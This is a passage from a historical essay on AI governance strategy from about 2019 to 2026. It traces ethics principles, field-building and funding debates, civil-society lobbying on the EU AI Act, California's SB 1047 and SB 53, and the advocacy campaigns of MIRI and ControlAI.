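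Many combinations of ethical principle and development stage had few or no tools. Tools clustered around explicability at the testing stage, partly because explaining an algorithm's output looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. Very few tools helped anyone assess a system's effects on individuals after its release, and even fewer helped assess its effects on society. Most tools came with too little guidance for a developer to use them, and those with published code often required a high level of skill.

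Even the tools in the crowded square were disappointing. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a result. That helps an engineer, but the person affected learns little about what the system has inferred about them. Another approach explains a decision by describing what would have changed it. Morley and colleagues give the case of a lender that refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's gender. The lender could defeat the purpose of the principle by truthfully saying that a much higher income would have led to approval, without mentioning the real reason.

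They also saw that companies might not fix this themselves, because ethical work adds cost and the first firm to do it thoroughly could fall behind its competitors. Researchers kept using the grid, and *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) reused it in an appendix, but this is little evidence that developers used it too.

### A vocabulary for later law

The best reply to these critics is that they judged principles by the wrong result. A principle might not change any developer's conduct in 2019 but still help legislators write a law a few years later. Mittelstadt accepted that the approach would count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users.

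The clearest evidence concerns definitions. A law on AI has to define AI, and the OECD's expert group worked on this as well as on values. Its report offered a common understanding of an "AI system" and described the stages such a system goes through (OECD). The OECD says governments have since used both in laws, regulations and guidance. It revised the definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a very similar one. When ministers updated the Principles in 2024, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them (OECD's *Evolving with innovation*).

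Morley and colleagues made a related case, calling the emerging consensus "fragile" but a necessary building block, because people cannot design systems together or judge the results without some common terms. They thought governments might set requirements and let developers choose how to meet them, with tools like those on their grid providing evidence of compliance. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed a use for principles that needed no law. Before a system was released, a company's internal auditors would examine how it might fail to meet the company's published principles. This would give vague promises some consequence, although the company would still choose them and employ the auditors.

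The defenders' reply is partly right. The definition of an AI system passed most visibly into law, but people can agree on that without agreeing about fairness. It is also hard to know how much the OECD's definition mattered, because legislators in Brussels would have needed one anyway and could have found or written another. The critics' fear of delay and the defenders' claim about vocabulary may both be right, since company principles could have weakened the case for regulation in 2018, while intergovernmental principles made regulation easier to draft in 2021. A group that planned to use the text in later legislation had a better theory of how principles would have an effect than one that stopped at the principle, though the second would still have done some good by accident.

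### Preparing people for later decisions

The other strategy started from doubt about whether anyone yet knew what to write. Dafoe (2020) explained the reasoning in *AI Governance*. At some point, people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state will make important decisions about AI, and research helps if it leaves behind assets that improve those decisions. An asset might be a technical solution or a strategic insight, but also a trusted adviser or a shared view of the risks.

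Under what Dafoe called the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. Vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic fits this model well because everybody knew what the product was for. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from how the work affects the people involved. Researchers become more competent, experts from other subjects join them, junior staff get training and jobs, and thoughtful people gain the authority to be heard. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these effects and the rest from the written product. He thought the product counted for more in technical AI safety research, but still for less than half of the value.

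Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have planned for, including espionage, events in Eastern Europe, and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. The most serious plan for international control needed the technical ability of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and then suffered from poor advocacy. Dafoe concluded that a blueprint for controlling AI, written many years ahead, was almost certain to fail, but that planning would leave people better prepared. The example supports having experts ready, but it also shows the limits of doing so, because international control failed even though the experts of 1946 were exceptionally able and had access to power.

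The 80% figure was a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. In practice, it changed what counted as success. If most of the value lies in people, a report that no official reads may have been worth funding because its author learned from writing it. That could well be true, but it makes failure hard to detect. An organisation following this model needs another test, such as whether its former staff hold relevant posts five years later and whether officials consult them.

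Dafoe still valued written work and thought good research products were probably the best way to build a field, much as governments award science grants on merit while counting on wider benefits such as training. He also wanted the field to have close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, a "Metropolis" rather than an isolated "Island". He added in a note that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem becomes clearer, more urgent and in need of a written solution. A regulator with a deadline for publishing guidance is in that position, so by Dafoe's own reasoning there would later be grounds to revise the field-building strategy.

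### Few goals that were clearly good

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, described the same problem from a funder's perspective in 2021. He was writing for longtermists, who consider improving the very long-run future a leading moral priority and therefore worry especially about human extinction. Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good ways to spend money on AI governance. The obstacle that mattered most for strategy was a shortage of intermediate goals, meaning nearer aims that would clearly make a good final outcome more likely.

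Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower progress in AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A funder without a view on this cannot tell whether to support or oppose a policy that slows development. He suspected there was less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had been in the field long enough to form their own views.

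The lack of clear goals made the shortage of suitable people worse. Muehlhauser guessed that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world, few of whom had the skills for AI governance. With clear goals, Open Philanthropy could have funded anyone who pursued them effectively, whatever their motives. Instead, it had to rely more on people who shared its outlook and could judge for themselves as events unfolded. Research to identify better goals was also hard to hand to outsiders, because it was difficult to define a useful project for someone who did not take a longtermist perspective.

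Open Philanthropy therefore funded research on which goals to pursue, work towards a few aims it already thought worthwhile, and a good deal of training and career support. One of those aims was still to raise awareness, specifically of how hard it is to be highly confident that a complex AI system is safe. Muehlhauser advised individuals to spend years building skill and credibility in government or at leading companies, so that they would be in place for what he called "crunch time", a period when the most important decisions might come close together. He guessed that if such a period came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

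A reader with experience of helping governments make long-term decisions disputed Muehlhauser's warning that several people had tried to clarify intermediate goals and found it very hard. The reader saw almost no sign of such attempts, such as lists of plausible goals, scenario exercises or comparisons of policy options. Staff at several leading organisations had told the reader that this policy research was not happening, or was somebody else's job. The reader had also found it fairly easy to identify a sensible goal, which was that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions. The reader used this goal to develop specific proposals, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

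Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time. He said that a fair amount had been done in private over the years, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Even making governments better informed about AI lacked general support, although some who objected thought it unimportant rather than harmful. Both accounts may be accurate, because outsiders can't tell whether private work that convinces nobody was ever done, nor can they correct its mistakes. The reader's goal was also safe partly because it favoured competent government without specifying what such a government should do, and Muehlhauser's colleagues disagreed about that.

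The disagreement continued, and *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) sorted the field's views into 15 perspectives. "Path-setting" was the bet behind the OECD Principles that rules for today's AI could set a good precedent for more powerful systems. "Network-building" was close to Dafoe's approach. Others ranged from regulating future AI in advance to making sure that nobody builds it. One reader said the field should more or less pursue them all. Maas also favoured a mixture, but noted that some of the approaches interfere with each other. For example, a group trying to regulate future AI in advance has to talk to politicians about machines that match human abilities, while a group quietly building a network of advisers may not want anyone to raise the subject.

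### From research to implementation

In 2022 Sam Clarke offered a way to see how the different kinds of work fitted together. Clarke arranged them on a spectrum from foundational to applied:

- Strategy research identifies high-level goals. Forecasts of when very powerful AI might arrive belong here, because a slow programme of training experts makes less sense if it is coming soon.
- Tactics research designs plans for reaching a goal. One example is the Windfall Clause, a plan for sharing the gains from advanced AI, which might also give developers less reason to race one another.
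- Policy development turns a plan into a precise request, in language that a particular government or company could adopt.
- Advocacy works out who should make the request, to whom and when.
- Implementation is the job of the civil servants or company staff who put the policy into practice.

Field-building was separate from the spectrum because it supplied people for every part of it. Clarke also noted that knowledge flows back to researchers, who have to look for another proposal when advocates learn that one is politically impossible. Details at the applied end could decide whether a policy worked, since a small loophole can make a regulation useless. But Clarke thought that most policy work at that point should favour general measures, such as improving governments' capacity to monitor AI, because the technology's future was so uncertain.

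The spectrum starts earlier than the policy cycle, with choosing which outcomes to aim for, and makes it easier to see how the work was divided. The people writing principles had gone straight to policy development and advocacy aimed at governments, while the longtermist groups had concentrated on strategy and field-building and had produced comparatively little applied work.

There were also very few of them. Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. This estimate excludes people with other motives, who made up most of those then working on AI policy. A commenter pointed out that many of the organisations and projects Clarke listed also involved such people. Even with a generous allowance for them, the group was small for work that ranged from forecasting to drafting rules in several countries.

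Another commenter wanted case studies of ideas that had gone all the way from a thinker identifying a problem to a civil servant carrying out the solution. The commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had done so yet, and wondered whether there were examples in climate policy or nuclear risk. Nobody in the discussion named one from AI, but the frontier safety framework would get that far within a few years. Such a framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results.

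## 2021 to 2024: campaigning for binding law

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law covering AI systems across the EU, which gave campaigners a legal text to argue over. Some were already frustrated with principles. Thomas Metzinger, a professor of ethics on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, had wanted the group to rule out certain uses of AI, including systems that people can no longer understand or control. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported in *Byte by byte* (2023) that his idea was not seriously considered.

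Many of these organisations also wanted things that principles could not provide, such as the power to take a product off the market, a right to an explanation for rejected job applicants, and funding for inspectors. Companies were doing little voluntarily. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Stanford study that compared AI developers' conduct with draft EU requirements and found that developers rarely disclosed enough about their models' data, computing power and deployment. Even the Future of Life Institute, which had promoted the Asilomar principles, called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation" in *Protect the EU AI Act*.

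### Drafting, coalitions and access

After the Commission proposes an EU law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each prepare amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. They need specific wording for the law, so a general appeal for trustworthy AI is of little use to them.

In *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), Amnesty International and 113 other organisations called for changes to particular articles of the proposed Act. Ten of the groups drafted the text. One amendment would have applied the ban on manipulative systems without requiring proof of physical or psychological harm. The signatories included unions of app drivers, disability organisations, hackers' clubs and groups working with migrants, so the coalition could speak for many of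 the people AI systems would assess.

The drafters were already thinking about enforcement. The Commission expected each country's supervisory authority to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, which the drafters called "clearly insufficient". They also wanted the private bodies that write technical standards to handle only technical matters, leaving questions such as how to reduce bias to legislators.

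Companies could do the same work with far more staff. The negotiators used a table that set out the three institutions' positions side by side, with the draft agreement in a fourth column. Meta sent governments a 134-page version with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column instead. Companies also had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, including ten with Google, and 12 were with civil society. Members of the Parliament met industry in 185 of the 277 meetings they had registered by mid-October. These figures measure access rather than influence, but a group that has few meetings has fewer chances to explain its amendment or learn that a rival one is gaining support.

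### The European AI Fund

Several foundations had seen this weakness before the Commission published its proposal. They conceived the European AI Fund in 2019, according to Alliance magazine. It quoted an adviser's view that civil society and philanthropy had been "largely absent" from debates on digital transformation. Philea's *European AI Fund is launched by consortium of foundations working in Europe* (2020) reported that they launched the fund in September 2020 with a €1 million call for proposals. The founders included Mozilla, Luminate and the Open Society Foundations. They expected the Commission and national governments to settle Europe's digital plans over the next five years, and wanted public interest groups to have the staff and expertise to take part.

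The Fund then raised the sum to €1.55 million and divided it among 16 organisations, in grants lasting 12 to 18 months. The King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI* says the grants were meant to strengthen groups that already worked on AI and to bring in others whose members AI affected. European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and AlgorithmWatch were among the groups already working on AI. The newcomers included a patients' forum and organisations for sex workers and undocumented migrants.

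The Fund announced the grants in April 2021, the same month as the Commission's proposal. Seven months later, at least six of the ten groups that drafted the civil society statement were grantees of the Fund. The money reached people who did the detailed legal work, though EDRi and Access Now would probably have done some of it anyway. The average grant was about €97,000, enough to employ perhaps one or two people. By 2023, technology companies were spending €113 million a year on lobbying the EU on all issues, including AI.

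In its *Annual Report 2023*, the renamed European AI & Society Fund credited its partners with helping to secure fundamental rights impact assessments in the Act, as well as redress for people whom AI systems discriminate against. Readers can check part of that claim against the drafting history of the assessments.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The Commission's proposal placed most obligations on providers, who develop AI systems, and few on deployers, who use them. The 114 organisations argued that a provider cannot foresee every use. They asked that deployers carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the proposal did not require, before using any system the law classed as high-risk. A welfare office that wanted to use software to select claimants for fraud checks, for example, would first have to work out whom the software might harm and how.

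In June 2023, the Parliament added mandatory impact assessments to its version of the Act for all deployers, public and private. Governments were wary, and critics said the burden might deter companies from using AI in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* describes three alternatives from the Council, all limited to public authorities on the grounds that companies would face similar duties under a separate directive. More than 60 organisations wrote to the negotiators in September, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI*. In November, Equinet (2023), the network of national equality bodies, joined its human rights counterpart in asking the negotiators to keep the requirement for the private sector.

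| | Coalition's demands, 2021 and 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of high-risk systems | All deployers of high-risk systems | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services; also users of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| Rights | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Verify that the use complies with rights law | List specific risks of harm and the measures to take if they occur |
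| Environment | Include | Include | Not required |
| Outside views | Involve civil society and affected people | Take account of stakeholders' representatives | Not required |
| Publication | All assessments | Some deployers, including public authorities | Summaries from public authorities, but not from police or migration authorities |

The coalition won the duty without much of its content. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi and other groups, records that in the last stages negotiators removed the requirement to consult outsiders. It also notes that a deployer can list a risk without having to decide whether it is acceptable. The welfare office could therefore comply by describing the harm its software might do and how it would respond afterwards.

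The Fund's claim is fairly well supported. The proposal did not include the duty, the coalition asked for it in 2021, and the Parliament adopted a similar version in 2023. Both versions covered environmental effects, which is unusual for an assessment of rights and suggests that legislators had read the coalition's text. But EU data protection law already required a comparable assessment for personal data, so legislators may well have thought of extending the idea to AI on their own.

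### Duties on general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to their purpose, such as sorting job applications, but a general-purpose model such as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, has no single purpose. The Council's first attempt to deal with this would have helped the developers of such models, because under the wording in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, their systems would not count as having an "intended purpose" and would largely escape the law.

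In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Future of Life Institute proposed replacement articles that defined general-purpose systems and required their developers to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to other companies in the supply chain, and register in an EU database. An independent body would check each system before it went on sale. The institute argued that one flaw could spread to hundreds of products, and that a small European company building on an American model could not inspect or repair it. This argument appealed to businesses as well as to people worried about risk, because the proposed rules would move costs from many small firms to a few large ones.

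That same month, French officials chairing the Council's negotiations proposed requirements for these systems. By late 2022 the Council had agreed that some of the high-risk rules should apply to them, but left the difficult details to the Commission. ChatGPT then drew much more attention to the subject. In March 2023, the two members leading the Parliament's work suggested treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI with lobbyists that month.

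Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the law to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, which would have put most of the burden on their customers. The AI Now Institute and others argued against exempting the original developers, in a brief that the Mozilla Foundation published with 57 further signatories. Under the Parliament's compromise, developers of "foundation models", its term for models that others can adapt to many tasks, would have to deal with foreseeable risks and register their models, but the models would not automatically count as high-risk.

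The talks stalled on 10 November 2023 because France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). American companies had lobbied hard, but the French government also hoped that Mistral, a new company in Paris, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, had said the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. On 27 November, industry associations objected in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals' scopes and definitions were unclear.

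Negotiators reached a deal in December that kept binding duties. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with exemptions for some open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Corporate Europe Observatory had been too pessimistic when it concluded, a month before the deal, that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing such requirements.

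The Future of Life Institute got part of what it had asked for in 2022. The law covers general-purpose models by default and places duties on their original developers, but it does not require an independent body to approve a model before sale. The institute's influence is harder to trace than the coalition's. By the institute's own account, Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, had already suggested a version of its definition, and ChatGPT would have forced legislators to address the subject in any case.

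### California's SB 1047

In California, supporters of binding rules got SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, through the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut down models under their control, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm". The California Senate's analysis of an early version gives examples of such harm, including mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

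The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and labour unions supported it. So did some AI company employees, who said in a letter that testing models for severe harms was feasible (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024)). Anthropic gave cautious support after Wiener amended the bill, partly at the company's suggestion (THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024)).

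OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, opponents "across the ideological spectrum" made the main argument against the bill, which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Microsoft and OpenAI had made a similar argument in Brussels.

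The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for anything risky. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and convened a group of experts to advise on them.

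A year later, Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, which also uses the computing power spent on training to determine which models it covers. This suggests that the size threshold was not the decisive objection to SB 1047. The two bills differ much more in what they require. According to the California Assembly, a committee version of SB 53 had developers disclose whether they could shut a model down but did not require them to keep that ability. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors backed the new bill, as did Anthropic.

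Most of SB 1047's well-known supporters were what *The Advocacy Strategy Framework* calls influencers, and after the vote the only decision maker who mattered was Governor Newsom. His veto message opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and two of the bill's most prominent opponents came from his own party. In Brussels, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act itself, and the EU institutions argued mainly about what it should contain. A coalition there could lose half of an amendment in the trilogues and keep the rest. Newsom could only accept or reject SB 1047 as a whole, so the sponsors' earlier concessions secured nothing that year.

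### The Future of Life Institute's account of 2024

In its *Annual Report 2024*, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI governance had "moved from aspiration to reality" during the year. It cited the AI Act, which entered into force in August, and said it had "helped shape" the law. It also called the California veto a setback and described voluntary measures as insufficient, including the safety commitments companies made before the Seoul summit.

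The claim is true of the adoption of law in Europe, where governments had moved from endorsing principles to accepting a regulation backed by fines. But no company had to comply with the Act in 2024, because its first bans did not apply until February 2025. In California, the bill that the institute made the focus of its US work did not become law. The institute predicted that similar efforts would eventually succeed, and a weaker bill, SB 53, later became law.

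The institute's spending is better evidence of its change of strategy. In 2024 the institute spent $5.3 million, nearly a third of its total, on policy research, outreach and advocacy, whereas its best-known programme in 2015 had funded scientists. It still spent more on grants, $8.4 million, but some of that money also went to campaigning organisations, including $250,000 to Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under an earlier name.

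### Strengthening a weak law

Many campaigners thought lawmakers had weakened the AI Act too much before adopting it. Their clearest example was the "filter" for high-risk systems. Under the Commission's proposal, any system in a listed area such as employment or education would have counted as high-risk. The final Act lets a provider decide that its system poses no significant risk and avoid most of the duties. Over a hundred organisations objected to the filter during the negotiations, and the Parliament's lawyers warned that it left companies too much freedom.

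Amnesty International and its partners blame "heavy industry lobbying" for the filter. This is plausible, since Uber had complained about the automatic classification of employment systems and Microsoft welcomed the possibility of opting out. But industry lobbying does not explain the Act's exemption for national security or its weaker rules for police and border authorities. Governments themselves wanted those provisions, and a coalition with as much access to officials as industry had might still have failed to stop them.

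Some campaigners planned on the basis that a weak law can become stronger as authorities apply it. Amnesty and its partners intended to get "as many wins out of this Regulation as possible" during implementation, and European Civic Forum's *Packed with loopholes* urged groups to contribute to the official template for impact assessments. There is also a legal argument for this approach. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, argues that Article 27, which requires these assessments, sets only a minimum. National authorities could carry out deeper assessments, or decide not to use a system, without breaking EU law. The welfare office could therefore consult claimants even though the negotiators deleted that requirement. But this depends on public bodies choosing to do more than the law demands, and Gill-Pedro finds much less room for countries to add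 to the duties of providers.

Implementation can also weaken a law. In June 2026, before most of the high-risk duties had begun to apply, the EU adopted amendments known as the AI Omnibus. These postponed many of those duties until December 2027 and reduced what providers must publish when they use the filter. EDRi and eight other organisations warned in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that implementation was becoming a "second legislative arena", in which companies could attack rules they had failed to stop earlier. The amendments kept the impact assessments and the duty to register systems that providers had exempted, although the Commission had proposed abolishing that duty. But campaigners who had hoped to improve the 2024 text during these years had to spend part of them defending it.

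## 2023 to 2026: groups that moved towards public campaigning

The coalitions that worked on the AI Act and SB 1047 accepted less than they wanted, partly because a weak rule might become stronger later. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, other groups concluded that AI was advancing too quickly for technical research or private advice to keep up, and that politicians would reject adequate measures until they and their voters were much more alarmed.

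### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, nearly three times as many as the institute's letter of 2015, but no leading company paused and no government forced one to.

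The letter specified an action, who should take it and a time limit, so anyone could see that its main request had failed. It also called for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm, among other measures. Versions of several of these appeared in later bills, though the letter was hardly their only source.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that asked for much less. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it by its release on 30 May. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction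 Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

The Center for AI Safety's short *Statement on AI Risk* explains that many experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to create "common knowledge" among them of how many others were worried. An official could then raise the subject by citing the AI companies' chief executives who had signed. Signing required little of those executives, and they went on building more powerful models. But other campaigners soon found the statement useful, and two of the groups that moved furthest towards public campaigning relied on it.

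### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives up on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the five small institutes that Open Philanthropy listed in 2015, was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003 it had turned to alignment, the technical problem of making such systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In December 2020 its president, Nate Soares, wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it moved to policy and communications.

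MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two reasons for the move in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had less hope of a technical solution, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected, and it had slightly more hope of a political one. An article in *TIME* by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the extinction statement, also suggested that people would listen. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he considered every other known plan even less likely to succeed.

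The communications strategy MIRI published in 2024 has the single objective of convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) everywhere. MIRI rejected the kind of bargaining that produced the AI Act. Legislators form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI expected this process to weaken any law until it was ineffective. It concluded that governments would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if officials really believed that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. The institute therefore decided to be blunt, and accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

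Whether this is sensible depends on how much good a partial measure can do. If any uncontrolled superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would be fatal, a law that delays it by a few months does little good. But a group that refuses to bargain loses a useful opportunity if incident reports and inspections make stricter rules easier to pass later. MIRI's interim request falls between these positions. It asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development if they later decide to. That would take a great deal of implementation work, such as tracking advanced chips.

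In a note in the update, a dissenter at MIRI argued that research was the institute's real advantage beyond the short term. The dissenter wanted technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies, and work on how to write safety standards that use sound measurements. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

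The change showed in both budget and staff. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, within its range for 2019 to 2024, but on different work. For 2026, it projected spending $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, largely into governance. MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment work, although it had concluded that the whole field was moving "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

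The main product of the new strategy was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list in 2025. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it did not yet know how far its conversations with them would lead to action. It also said it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments worked, which suggests that nobody had been doing this full-time during the book campaign.

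Donors were slow to respond at first, and MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) later reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had long funded Open Philanthropy, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. By June 2026 MIRI was running a daily news service on AI that covered jobs and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explained that readers who came for those subjects might be more open to MIRI's views on the long-term danger.

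### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but it approaches legislators one at a time. Andrea Miotti (2026) argues in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that countries will not accept the downsides of stopping superintelligence unless their leaders understand the danger, and that most of those leaders have never heard of it. The group's staff therefore try to meet every relevant politician, explain the risk and ask for their public support. Under this plan, informed governments would then pass national bans and form a coalition with inspections and sanctions, like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

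The group started writing to UK politicians in December 2024, with no contacts. Its published numbers count several different things:

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 110+ | UK lawmakers supporting its campaign statement |
| March 2026 | 279 | Lawmakers briefed in all countries |
| March 2026 | 90+ | US congressional offices briefed |
| May 2026 | 125 | UK lawmakers supporting its campaign statement |

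The figure of 125 comes from *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), which compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain. Its two authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. The paper divides the total into 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 members of the devolved legislatures, who cannot vote on UK-wide law. The total therefore includes about 46 of the 650 MPs.

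ControlAI reports having briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, of whom only 18 were members, by the count in the comparison. The 160,000 messages to politicians in the impact report came from about 30,000 people, or roughly five each. In Britain, constituents' emails produced an estimated five to ten of the supporters, so the briefings produced most of them.

About half of the UK politicians who met ControlAI and were not already supporters signed up. This is impressive for a team of about three, although politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. The comparison with other campaigns ranks ControlAI's at or near the top for speed, but this depends on which politicians one counts. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI had about half as many MPs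 after 16 months, on a much less familiar subject. Friends of the Earth, with a far larger staff, spent three and a half years on its Big Ask campaign and secured the Climate Change Act.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which politicians sign, is also milder than the organisation's aims. It warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but it does not ask for a ban. A supporter of the statement could still want Britain to build more AI. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign in Parliament, said success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

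The group then tried to turn this support into law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment, which is similar to MIRI's off-switch, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by May. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had shown that it could quickly move legislators from awareness to a public position, but most of them were backbenchers, and ministers decided whether the government would act on their proposals.

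### Did the field pay for too little advocacy?

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong rules on advanced AI until it ran out of money and closed in 2025. While trying to save it, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a series of essays arguing that the field's funders had the wrong priorities. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argued that good policy ideas face organised opposition and inertia, so they need people whose job is to put them in front of decision makers repeatedly. Green-Lowe counted about three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates in the United States. Much of the research was too abstract to help legislators, and usable proposals had nobody to promote them, so Green-Lowe wanted many of the researchers to become advocates.

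The count came from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, so it depended on a judgement of who was an advocate. Even an accurate count would not show the right ratio of advocates to researchers, which depends on how much one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher. Dafoe had valued research as a way to train future advisers, and Muehlhauser had valued it as a way to find goals worth advocating. By 2025 the search for goals was less pressing, because legislators in several places had asked for comments on actual bills.

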